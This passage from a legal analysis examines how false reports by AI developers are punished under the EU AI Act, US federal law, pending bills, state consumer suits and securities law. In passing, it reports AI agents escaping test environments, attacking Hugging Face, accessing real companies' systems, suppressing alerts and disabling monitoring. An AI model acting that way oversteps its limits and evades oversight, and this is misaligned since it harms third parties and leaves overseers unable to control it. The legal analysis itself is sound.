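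It is too early to conclude much from the lack of fines. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened its first case under that law within months but imposed no fines in the first year.

Staffing is a more serious concern. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With so few people, the office has to choose which answers to check closely. The Commission has said it will place more trust in companies that signed its voluntary code of practice, and non-signatories can expect more requests and more detailed questions. This seems a sensible way to ration effort, but a false answer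 from a signatory may get less scrutiny.

### Does the Act cover internal testing?

A provider could also object that the Commission had no right to request the information. Article 91 covers only information needed to assess compliance with the Act, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The relevant recital, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, extends this exemption to companies developing commercial products. The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins both happened during tests.

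Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell thought it was a stretch to say that a developer had put an escaped agent into service.

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. In the official's view, this had happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

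Scannell's reading seems closer to the text. The exemption ends when a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, and an accidental escape is neither of these in the ordinary sense. The exemption also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory to gather data. An agent that breaks out of a closed test doesn't fit that definition well.

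The Commission has a better argument about models that a company already uses in its own work. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover a model even if its developer never releases it. On that view, a model that writes code for the developer's own engineers could already be in service.

The European Union's options for dealing with incorrect answers from model providers now matter to more companies. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that one of Google's Gemini models accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

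The exemption matters less for false answers than for the incidents themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have models on the EU market, and the Act requires them to secure those models and assess their risks. How well a company contains a model during testing is relevant to both duties. A false answer about containment would therefore probably be punishable even if the escape broke no EU rule, although a company could contest this in court.

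### How a case would run

The Commission's procedural rules for model providers took effect in August 2026. The Commission can request information and evaluate a model before it opens formal proceedings. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market based on preliminary evidence that the provider broke the AI Act.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The provider's external lawyers and experts can normally see the full file, while the provider gets versions with other parties' secrets removed. The reply must be correct, complete and not misleading. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

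The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each new request for information restarts that period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years. A company that gave a false answer in September 2026 could therefore face a fine as late as September 2036. The long period matters because a false figure may be discovered only when an employee leaves or results from a later model contradict it. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incorrect information.

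A separate draft, which the Commission published on 12 October, would set similar time limits for the AI systems it supervises directly. Rijo reports that the Commission planned to adopt the draft by the end of the year. The draft does not change the rules for model providers.

### Earlier fines for wrong answers

The Commission has much more experience of punishing false answers in merger cases, where it can fine a company up to 1% of turnover for each infringement. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. The Commission later found that such matching was technically possible at the time and that Facebook staff knew it.

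General Electric told the Commission in 2017 that it was not developing an offshore wind turbine more powerful than its existing one, while offering customers a turbine with twice the output. Sigma-Aldrich, a chemicals company that Merck was buying, failed to disclose a research project closely linked to a business that Merck had agreed to sell to win approval for the purchase.

The European Commission did not fine a company for an incomplete reply in an antitrust investigation until September 2025, when it fined Eurofield, which makes synthetic turf. Commission officials had raided several companies in the industry and then sent Eurofield a simple request for information, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission first fine for incomplete reply to request for information*. The Commission considered Eurofield at least negligent. Eurofield knew that officials suspected its first reply was incomplete,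 and it could have asked them what they wanted, according to Mondaq's *European Commission imposes unprecedented fine for incomplete information in an antitrust investigation*.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, fined TikTok for giving it wrong data on how many people used its parental controls. It also fined the company behind OnlyFans for saying that its age-estimation software challenged anyone who looked younger than 23, when the setting was 20.

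| Company and year of fine | Fine | Legal maximum | How the error came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2017 | €110 million | 1% of turnover for each of two infringements | WhatsApp announced in 2016 that it would link accounts |
| General Electric, 2019 | €52 million | 1% of turnover | A third party gave the Commission information |
| Sigma-Aldrich, 2021 | €7.5 million | 1% of turnover for each of three infringements | Apparently through the buyer of the business for sale |
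| TikTok, 2024 | £1.875 million | 5% of relevant revenue or £250,000, whichever is higher | TikTok told Ofcom |
| OnlyFans, 2025 | £1.05 million | 5% of relevant revenue or £250,000, whichever is higher | The company told Ofcom after learning of the error from its software supplier |
| Eurofield, 2025 | €172,000 | 1% of turnover | The Commission compared the reply with other evidence |

The largest of these fines were well below the maximum. Facebook paid roughly 20% of it, and General Electric about 5%. If the Commission treats AI companies similarly, the fine for a false answer is likely to be far below the 3% cap.

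In each case, the error was discovered because someone had information besides the reply itself. Some similar sources exist for AI. A released model may show an ability that its provider denied, much as WhatsApp's announcement contradicted Facebook, and a cloud company that rents out chips may know roughly how much compute a developer used. But General Electric had to show customers its turbine to sell it, whereas an AI developer has no commercial reason to show anyone a bad result from an internal safety test.

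TikTok and OnlyFans corrected their own figures and still paid fines. A company that finds an old mistake in its reply to the AI Office therefore can't assume it will avoid a fine by admitting it, and may be tempted to stay quiet if nobody outside the company could discover the mistake.

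## When is a false answer to a US federal survey a crime?

A false answer to a federal survey is a crime if the person who gave it knew it was false and it could have influenced the government. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The federal law is harsher than the California and EU rules, but it covers fewer kinds of error because it excludes careless mistakes. It also applies to statements that a company volunteers, which matters for AI because no federal survey currently appears to compel developers to report on their models.

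### What prosecutors have to prove

Section 1001 of the federal criminal code (*18 U.S. Code § 1001*) makes it a crime to conceal a material fact through a "trick, scheme, or device", to make a materially false statement, or to use a document that one knows contains such a statement. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, publishes separate jury instructions for each version of the offence. In every version, the person must act "knowingly and willfully", and the matter must be within the jurisdiction of a branch of the federal government.

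Jurisdiction is rarely in doubt when an agency had legal authority to send out the survey. Materiality is also fairly easy to prove, because nobody at the agency needs to have believed the answer.

Falsity can be harder to prove because courts generally do not treat a literally true but misleading answer as false. Prosecutors can charge an omission as concealment, but only if the law required the person to disclose the missing fact. In 2008 a federal appeals court threw out concealment charges against David Safavian, a former official who had sought ethics advice about a golf trip with a lobbyist, because no specific rule required Safavian to disclose more.

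A developer might run five pathogen tests, get one alarming result and report only the other four. This could be criminal concealment if a mandatory survey requires every result, but it may be legal if the survey only requires a description of the developer's testing.

The state of mind requirement keeps most other errors from being crimes. Since 2014 the Justice Department has accepted that "willfully" in section 1001 means the speaker knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which law it broke. Prosecutors must prove this beyond reasonable doubt, and they normally have five years to bring charges.

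A court can fine an individual up to $250,000 and an organisation up to $500,000 for each offence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sentencing Classification and Default Federal Criminal Fines by Authorized Prison Term*. Section 3571(d), which the Justice Department (2024) reproduces in its manual for tax prosecutors, can raise these limits to twice the gross gain from the offence or twice the loss to others, unless working out the amount would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing.

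Suppose a false answer let a developer release a model three months early and earn $200 million by doing so. The maximum fine would be $400 million. But the Supreme Court held in *Southern Union* (2012) that a jury must find any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine, again beyond reasonable doubt. The developer would argue that it would have released the model on the same day anyway, so it gained nothing from the lie. I think $500,000 per false answer is the more realistic maximum in most cases.

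### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

Prosecutors have to prove what a company knew through its employees. A company is criminally responsible for what employees do as part of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. This basic rule dates from 1909, when the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for illegal rebates that one of its managers had paid. A company can therefore be guilty if a compliance manager knowingly enters a false figure to keep it below a threshold, even if the chief executive didn't know.

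The outcome is much less clear when several employees each know only part of the facts. If one engineer switches off the approval step and a colleague unknowingly reports that it is always on, nobody has lied, even though the company's employees together knew enough to answer correctly.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew. The bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, and the court reasoned that a company should not escape liability by dividing up knowledge among its staff. Other courts have been reluctant to apply this reasoning to false statements. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected it in a civil case against SAIC, a government contractor, because it could make a company liable for knowingly making a false statement even if no individual there knew the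 statement was false.

The reasoning in the SAIC case seems more convincing for a crime that depends on lying, and under it the company with the disabled approval step would not have violated section 1001. But a company can't protect itself just by having an innocent employee sign the form. If an engineer gives a colleague a false number knowing that it will go to the government, the engineer is guilty of causing the false statement. Courts also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A manager who strongly suspects that a figure is wrong, and tells staff not to send the data that would confirm it, is treated roughly the same as one who knows.

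The best evidence is usually a message, draft or spreadsheet showing that the company had the right figure before it submitted the wrong one. Almost all of it is inside the company, so prosecutors need a reason to start looking.

### Surveys that companies must answer

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on military supply, lets the president demand reports from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, among others. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it to send mandatory surveys to industries such as chipmaking. Congress renews the Act for a few years at a time, but the power to demand information lasts for two years after any lapse.

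Wilfully refusing to answer carries up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine under the Act. That makes it a Class A misdemeanour. The text of section 3571 from GPO, the government's publisher, allows a fine of up to $200,000 for an organisation that commits one, so a company could probably be fined more than $10,000. Under either limit, refusing carries a much lighter penalty than lying, but officials would notice a refusal at once and could ask a court to order an answer.

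In October 2023, President Biden used the Act for AI in Executive Order 14110. The order told Commerce to require companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they trained it, how they protected its weights and how it performed in safety tests. Companies also had to report the location and size of any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would pass the model threshold in less than 12 days. In January 2024, the White House announced that developers had started to report.

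In September 2024 BIS proposed to make this a regular duty. Each quarter, companies would have told the bureau about any current training run or cluster above the thresholds, and any planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than about 15 companies.

As in California, a company that undercounted its compute would have filed nothing. Deliberately not filing would still have been illegal as a wilful failure to report, and perhaps also as concealment under section 1001.

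President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce never finalised the rule. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so Commerce could send AI developers another mandatory survey without new legislation. A company might challenge such a survey in court by arguing, as critics of the Biden order did, that Congress meant the Act for defence production and not for supervising AI.

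Nothing comparable seems to have replaced these surveys. In September 2026 the advocacy group ARI (2026) and dozens of allies told Senate leaders in a letter that AI companies' transparency commitments "are ultimately only voluntary". AI companies still have to answer general business surveys, such as the Census Bureau's economic census, but these cover things like revenue and staff.

The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, can compel companies to answer questions about electricity use, which is only a rough guide to how much training a developer has done. A bill announced by Sen. Warner's office (2026) would make large AI data centres publish their energy and water use, emissions and backup generation, but not what they compute.

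### Statements that companies volunteer

Section 1001 can apply to a false statement that nobody was required to make. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), a man had voluntarily called the FBI with a false story that his wife had been kidnapped, and the Secret Service with a false story that she was plotting to kill the president. The Supreme Court held that section 1001 applied because both agencies had authority to investigate what he had reported.

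The same reasoning applies to the voluntary testing framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026. Developers can give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A developer could decline to take part without breaking section 1001. But if it gave federal testers a more cautious model than the one it planned to release and told them they were the same, that would be a knowing false statement in a federal matter.

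Materiality should be easy to prove in such a case. Lawfare also reports that Commerce used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. If the government is willing to force a withdrawal, a developer's statements about a model's dangers can influence its decisions.

A voluntary scheme is weakest at dealing with omissions. A developer that doesn't mention its worst test result has probably not criminally concealed it unless it had a duty to disclose it. The framework's terms might create such a duty, but The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The threat of prosecution could also make companies more guarded, since the safest response to an awkward question in a voluntary process is to say less.

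Section 1001 does not normally cover statements a company makes only to the public, because they are not made in a federal matter. A false sentence in a system card, for example, would not normally be covered unless the company also submitted the card to an agency. Consumer-protection law and liability to investors are more relevant to such public statements.

### A developer reports 9×10²⁵ operations

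Suppose Commerce revives its survey with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a developer reports that it trained its new model with 9×10²⁵. The company's logs show that it used 9×10²⁵ in the first training run and another 3×10²⁵ in later reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results. The total is 1.2×10²⁶, which is over the threshold.

The answer is plainly material, because it determines whether the developer has to report anything else. It is also 25% below the full total, which is within the European Commission's 30% margin for estimates, but such a margin wouldn't help a company that knew the total and left part of it out.

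Whether the answer is false depends on the wording of the question. If Commerce only wrote "compute used to train the model", the developer could argue that training meant the first run. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *United States v. Whiteside* (2002), when it overturned the convictions of two hospital executives over how they had classified loan interest in Medicare cost reports. The rules were unclear, and prosecutors had not shown that the executives' reading was unreasonable. Under that approach, a developer might escape conviction even if it chose its reading to get the lower number.

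A clear definition removes most of this defence. BIS's 2024 proposal defined training broadly enough to cover fine-tuning (further training on narrower data). The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte, counts the original run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". Under that wording, a developer that left out reinforcement learning would have given a false answer. The developer could still dispute whether compute used to generate training data counts, because the bill does not mention it.

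If the definition is clear, the case would depend on what people at the company knew. If an analyst added up only the jobs labelled "pre-training" and nobody noticed, the answer is an error, not a crime. The same answer is a crime if the person responsible for the survey had a spreadsheet with the 1.2×10²⁶ total and wrote to a colleague, "leave out the RL so we stay under". It would also be damaging evidence if the company had given the EU's AI Office the higher figure for the same model under a similar definition, though the company could point to any real difference between the two questions.

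A developer that wants to rely on a narrow reading of a survey question can protect itself by stating its method next to the number. For example, it could answer "9×10²⁵, excluding reinforcement learning", which is true and lets Commerce ask for the excluded amount.

Repeating an honest mistake can also be a crime once the company knows about it. If the company discovers the missing 3×10²⁵ in May but repeats the old figure in its June answer, the June answer is knowingly false.

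Congress could avoid arguments about counting if it defined frontier models by what they can do. A July 2026 bill from Sen. Warner's office (2026) covers any model that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. Developers would have no total to understate, but it would be harder to prove that a developer lied when it said its model fell outside the definition.

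### Penalties in the bills before Congress

Several bills would add civil penalties, which don't require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

| Proposal | Penalty | What would trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Up to $1 million per violation, per day | Breaking the reporting rules, including by a knowingly inaccurate transparency report |
| Schatz–Warner bill (September 2026) | Up to $250,000 per violation, per day | Not complying with the bill's safety requirements |
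| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (September 2025) | At least $1 million per day | Not complying with a federal testing programme |
| Anthropic's public proposal (June 2026) | Tied to global revenue, rising with repeat violations | Breaking testing, publication or security duties |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed rules on false reports. It would bar developers from knowingly making an inaccurate statement, or "convey[ing] a false impression", about anything their transparency reports have to cover. The ban would cover routine details such as release dates, and the statement would not have to be material. Smaller frontier developers could owe the penalty too, unlike in California. If a court treated a false report as a continuing violation for as long as it stayed online, leaving it up for 90 days could cost the developer up to $90 million.

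But the ban covers only statements the developer knows are false, so it is weaker than California's against careless ones. The bill's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith seems to add little, since a developer can hardly make a statement in good faith while knowing it is false. The difference from California would matter more if Congress also overrode state law, as the June House draft, the Great American AI Act, would. A sincere but unreasonable claim about catastrophic risk could then go unpunished. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thinks its override of state laws makes it harmful on balance.

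The FRONTIER Act's ban covers only the public transparency reports. Developers would also send the Commerce Department incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and a knowing lie in those would fall under section 1001. Section 1001 would also apply to knowing lies under other proposals that have developers send information to federal officials. The U.S. House's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would have developers report incidents to a federal department. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a Senate plan to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

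The FRONTIER Act would go further for the largest developers. A licensed outside assessor would review their safety practices at least every six months, and the developer would then report to Commerce on the findings. The developer could owe up to $1 million a day for a material misrepresentation or omission in that report, and for this penalty the text does not require that it be knowing. If the assessor determined that something the developer said in an earlier report was no longer accurate, the assessor would have seven days to tell Commerce.

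The Schatz–Warner bill would set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Warner tried to pass it on 29 September by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Schatz also sponsors a separate bipartisan bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

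The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is unusual because its penalty of $1 million a day is a minimum. A court could not impose less on a small developer, or on one that made a minor mistake. The Energy Department would run the tests, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

Anthropic's June proposal would link penalties to revenue (Quartz, 2026). In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

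The lack of licensing could make false reports harder to catch. Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor that did its job badly could lose its licence to do this work. An unlicensed evaluator that overlooked a client's false figure would mainly risk its reputation.

Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

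## What do consumer-protection and securities laws add?

General laws against misleading the public cover many false statements that the AI-specific laws miss, and officials have been quicker to use them. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its safety claims in November 2026 under a decades-old consumer law, while the SB 53 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex had produced no public result after ten months. Developers that sell shares to the public, as Anthropic has since November 2026, can also be liable to investors for misleading them. But these laws protect consumers and investors, so they do little about a false figure in a confidential report to a regulator.

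### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI's company and the nonprofit foundation that oversees it. The suit grew out of the Hugging Face break-in and makes two legal claims. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). To prove that a practice was fraudulent under this law, the state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive members of the public, not that OpenAI knew it was false or that anyone lost money.

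The other claim is public nuisance, a danger or interference that affects a whole community. It depends on how dangerous OpenAI's testing was rather than on what the company said about it, so it matters less for the accuracy of reports.

In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to stop them breaking out. He alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off its experimental models and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

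The complaint's title page does not list SB 53 among the laws, and Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) lists no SB 53 penalty among the remedies. This is a little surprising, because Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring its own safety framework called for, and SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their frameworks. The older law has some advantages for a prosecutor, because it has no exception for reasonable statements made in good faith and doesn't require the state to connect a false statement to catastrophic risk. The state could still bring an SB 53 violation into the case later, since the ban on "unlawful" practices lets it rely on breaches of other statutes.

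According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Huo reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. Official questioning therefore produced new information. But the figure is self-reported, and nobody outside OpenAI seems to have checked it. "Lost control" could also describe anything from an agent visiting a website it shouldn't have to the attack on Hugging Face.

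Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to provide the details needed for checking. According to the state, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. Bonta had served one of these subpoenas at the end of September, as part of what *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) calls a formal investigation. Even with a subpoena, the state was in court over OpenAI's answers less than two months later.

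Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the conduct and pay civil penalties, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the break-in, and said the company had worked constructively with the attorney general's office.

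No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI could argue that its safety pages are contributions to a public debate, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made this argument after a California activist, Marc Kasky, sued it over press releases and letters defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled against Nike, because a company making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers is engaged in commercial speech. A statement such as "we test our models in isolated environments" seems close to that kind of factual claim.

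The suit could also discourage voluntary disclosure. Huo reports that California drew on OpenAI's own publications. Boone describes one of them, an October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to publish that report. Another developer with similar findings might now keep them private, although that would be risky if it still publicly promised close monitoring.

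### How $2,500 can become a large penalty

The maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The total could be small or very large, depending on what a court counts as a violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000.

Courts can count violations by the number of people who received a misleading statement. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court tied the number of violations to the number of customers misled, not the number of false sentences. If a million Californians had read a misleading safety claim, the theoretical maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion for each defendant.

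In California's case against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted each communication, such as a brochure, as a violation and set the penalty at $1,250 for each. In 2022 an appeals court removed some communications that the state had not proved were misleading but upheld 241,630 violations, for a total penalty of about $302 million.

Judges have wide discretion over these sums, but they must consider how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted, whether it was wilful, and the defendant's assets and net worth. The count could also be lower for a system card than for a brochure, because a 300-page technical document might have only a few thousand readers in California, and the state would need a reasonable way to estimate the number. The same false sentence could therefore bring a far larger penalty on the home page of a popular chatbot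 than in the document that regulators and researchers rely on.

If the state wins an injunction, deliberately violating it can cost another $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation. An injunction requiring OpenAI to report its testing incidents accurately might improve accuracy more than the original penalty, because the state would have a specific requirement to enforce.

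The Unfair Competition Law might also apply to smaller frontier developers, which SB 53 does not penalize for lying about catastrophic risk. The attorney general could probably treat such a lie as an unlawful business practice and seek an injunction and $2,500 per violation.

### Florida's suit and earlier cases over AI claims

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Its case is mostly about harm to ChatGPT's users. But four of its ten counts are for deceptive and unfair trade practices and one is for fraudulent misrepresentation, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reports.

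In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office objects to advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm or manage someone's healthcare without disclosing that the chatbot can make things up. It also seeks to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. The fraud count is the hardest to prove, because it generally requires showing that the speaker knew a statement was false and that someone was harmed by relying on it. The suit has little to do with the compute figures or risk assessments that developers send to governments, but it shows that a state can sue a developer over its safety claims without waiting for an AI law.

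Regulators have already punished smaller companies for exaggerating what their AI could do. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, has brought several of these cases. So have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, and the Texas attorney general.

| Company | Claim | What the authority alleged | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
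| Delphia (SEC, 2024) | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had not built this | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions (SEC, 2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 |
| Pieces Technologies (Texas, 2024) | Its medical software made fewer than one severe error per 100,000 | The figure was probably inaccurate | None |
| Presto Automation (SEC, 2025) | Its AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | None |
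| Workado (FTC, 2025) | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | Independent testing put accuracy at 53% | None |

Pieces denied that its figure was wrong. Its case and Workado's most closely resemble a false test result in a system card, and neither company paid anything. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can order the company to stop and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. Presto avoided a penalty partly because it had cooperated and was in poor financial condition.

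Founders who raise money with false claims can face criminal prosecution. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud, and the SEC also sued him. Saniger had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that the app's AI completed purchases on its own. Prosecutors said that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing them by hand.

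SEC examiners can inspect an investment adviser's records without suspecting wrongdoing, and this is how Delphia's false claim came to light. When examiners asked about the claim in 2021, Delphia admitted that it had not used its clients' data, but it kept making similar claims afterwards. Frontier developers face no equivalent routine inspection of their claims about AI.

### What changes when a developer sells shares to the public

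Federal law already forbids fraud in private fundraising, as Saniger's case shows. A stock-market listing adds stricter liability for what the company tells its first public investors and gives a large group of people a financial reason to sue.

The strictest rule covers the registration statement, the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that the law required. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake, but directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by proving that they investigated with reasonable care.

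Securities-law liability for a false prospectus covers honest mistakes, which most of the AI-specific laws excuse. Suppose a developer's prospectus includes the sincere but false claim that no internal model can change training code without human approval. The company sells shares at $80. When the truth comes out, they fall to $70 and investors sue. If the claim was material, investors could recover up to $10 a share, minus any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause. For 100 million shares, that would be up to $1 billion.

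Investors must sue under section 11 within a year of when they discovered the error or should have discovered it, and no later than three years after the offering. Claims over the prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 offering will therefore expire by November 2029. Investors must also show that they bought shares sold under that registration statement, which becomes difficult once employees and early backers start selling their own shares on the same market.

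After the offering, the main rule is the SEC's Rule 10b-5 against securities fraud. It can cover any public statement that investors would reasonably rely on, including a system card or an interview. The company must have intended to deceive investors or been reckless, not just careless. Investors who sue must also show that the falsehood caused their losses, but the SEC doesn't have to prove any losses.

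A listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer must also certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's procedures for getting important information to senior management. They sign a separate certification covering the company's finances and compliance with reporting rules. An officer who knowingly signs a false version of this second certification can face ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if they acted wilfully.

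The duty to have such procedures addresses cases where executives don't know what their own staff have found. In 2021 the SEC fined First American, a title insurance company, about $488,000 after its executives made public statements about a security flaw without knowing that its security staff had found it months earlier. The SEC did not accuse anyone of lying. An AI developer could be in a similar position if its executives describe its testing without knowing what the testing team has found. But the certifications cover only a company's periodic reports to the SEC, so no executive has to certify a system card.

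| Law | What the speaker must have known | Who can sue | What the company can owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Nothing | Public prosecutors, or people who lost money or property | Up to $2,500 per violation in public cases |
| Section 11 | Nothing, for the company | Buyers of the offered shares | Their losses, up to the offer price |
| Rule 10b-5 | That the statement was false, or recklessly ignored signs that it was | Investors and the SEC | Investors' losses, or SEC penalties |

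### When investors would care about a false safety claim

All of these securities rules cover a false statement only if it is material to investors. Under the Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important in light of the other available information. A fact can therefore matter to public safety without being material.

If a developer reported 9×10²⁵ operations instead of the true 1.2×10²⁶, investors would hardly care about the number itself. They might care a great deal if the higher figure would have brought the model under rules that delayed its release. A false claim that a model can't help make a pathogen would matter to investors if the truth would lose the company customers or lead the government to force the model's withdrawal, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

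Boeing's statements about the 737 MAX are the clearest example of safety claims that misled investors. After one of the planes crashed in 2018, the company assured the public that the model was safe, although it knew part of the flight-control system posed a safety problem. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay the SEC $200 million, and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, agreed to pay $1 million. The SEC charged them with negligence, which is enough for liability under some of the laws it enforces.

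Companies can also owe investors money for staying quiet about a problem they have found. In 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for years. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in its quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. In October *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug and the memo. Alphabet's shares fell, and investors sued. The company settled for $350 million in 2024.

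If an AI developer discovered dozens of escapes during testing but warned investors only that its models "could" behave unexpectedly, it would face much the same argument. But the Alphabet case depended on a newspaper obtaining an internal memo. Investors' lawyers are good at building a case once the share price falls, but they generally can't demand a company's documents until a judge lets a fraud case proceed.

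Securities law also treats complete silence differently from a half-truth. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5 over a pure omission, even if the company had a duty to disclose the fact. A developer that publishes four reassuring pathogen tests and hides the alarming fifth has told a half-truth and could be liable, but one that publishes no pathogen results is probably safe from this rule. A company with bad results therefore has a reason to publish less, unless another law requires it to publish them.

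### Vague promises and confidential reports

A statement like "Safety is core to our mission" is too vague for most courts to treat as a factual claim. Such statements, which lawyers call puffery, are rarely a basis for liability under consumer or securities law. In a 2017 case against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's ethics code, a federal appeals court in California held that the code was "inherently aspirational" and did not promise that everyone was following it. Developers' safety frameworks contain a lot of similar language about the company's aims.

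Specific descriptions of security practices are riskier. The SEC sued SolarWinds, a software company, in 2023 after Russian hackers used its product to break into government agencies. The following year a judge dismissed most of the case, including claims over general assurances in press releases and blog posts. But the judge let the SEC pursue its fraud claim over a statement on the company's website, which described particular password and access controls that SolarWinds allegedly did not have. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether that statement was fraudulent. The distinction would probably carry over to AI. A developer would take a greater legal risk by publishing "every test environment is cut off from the internet" than "we take containment seriously", because the first claim is specific enough for someone to prove it false.

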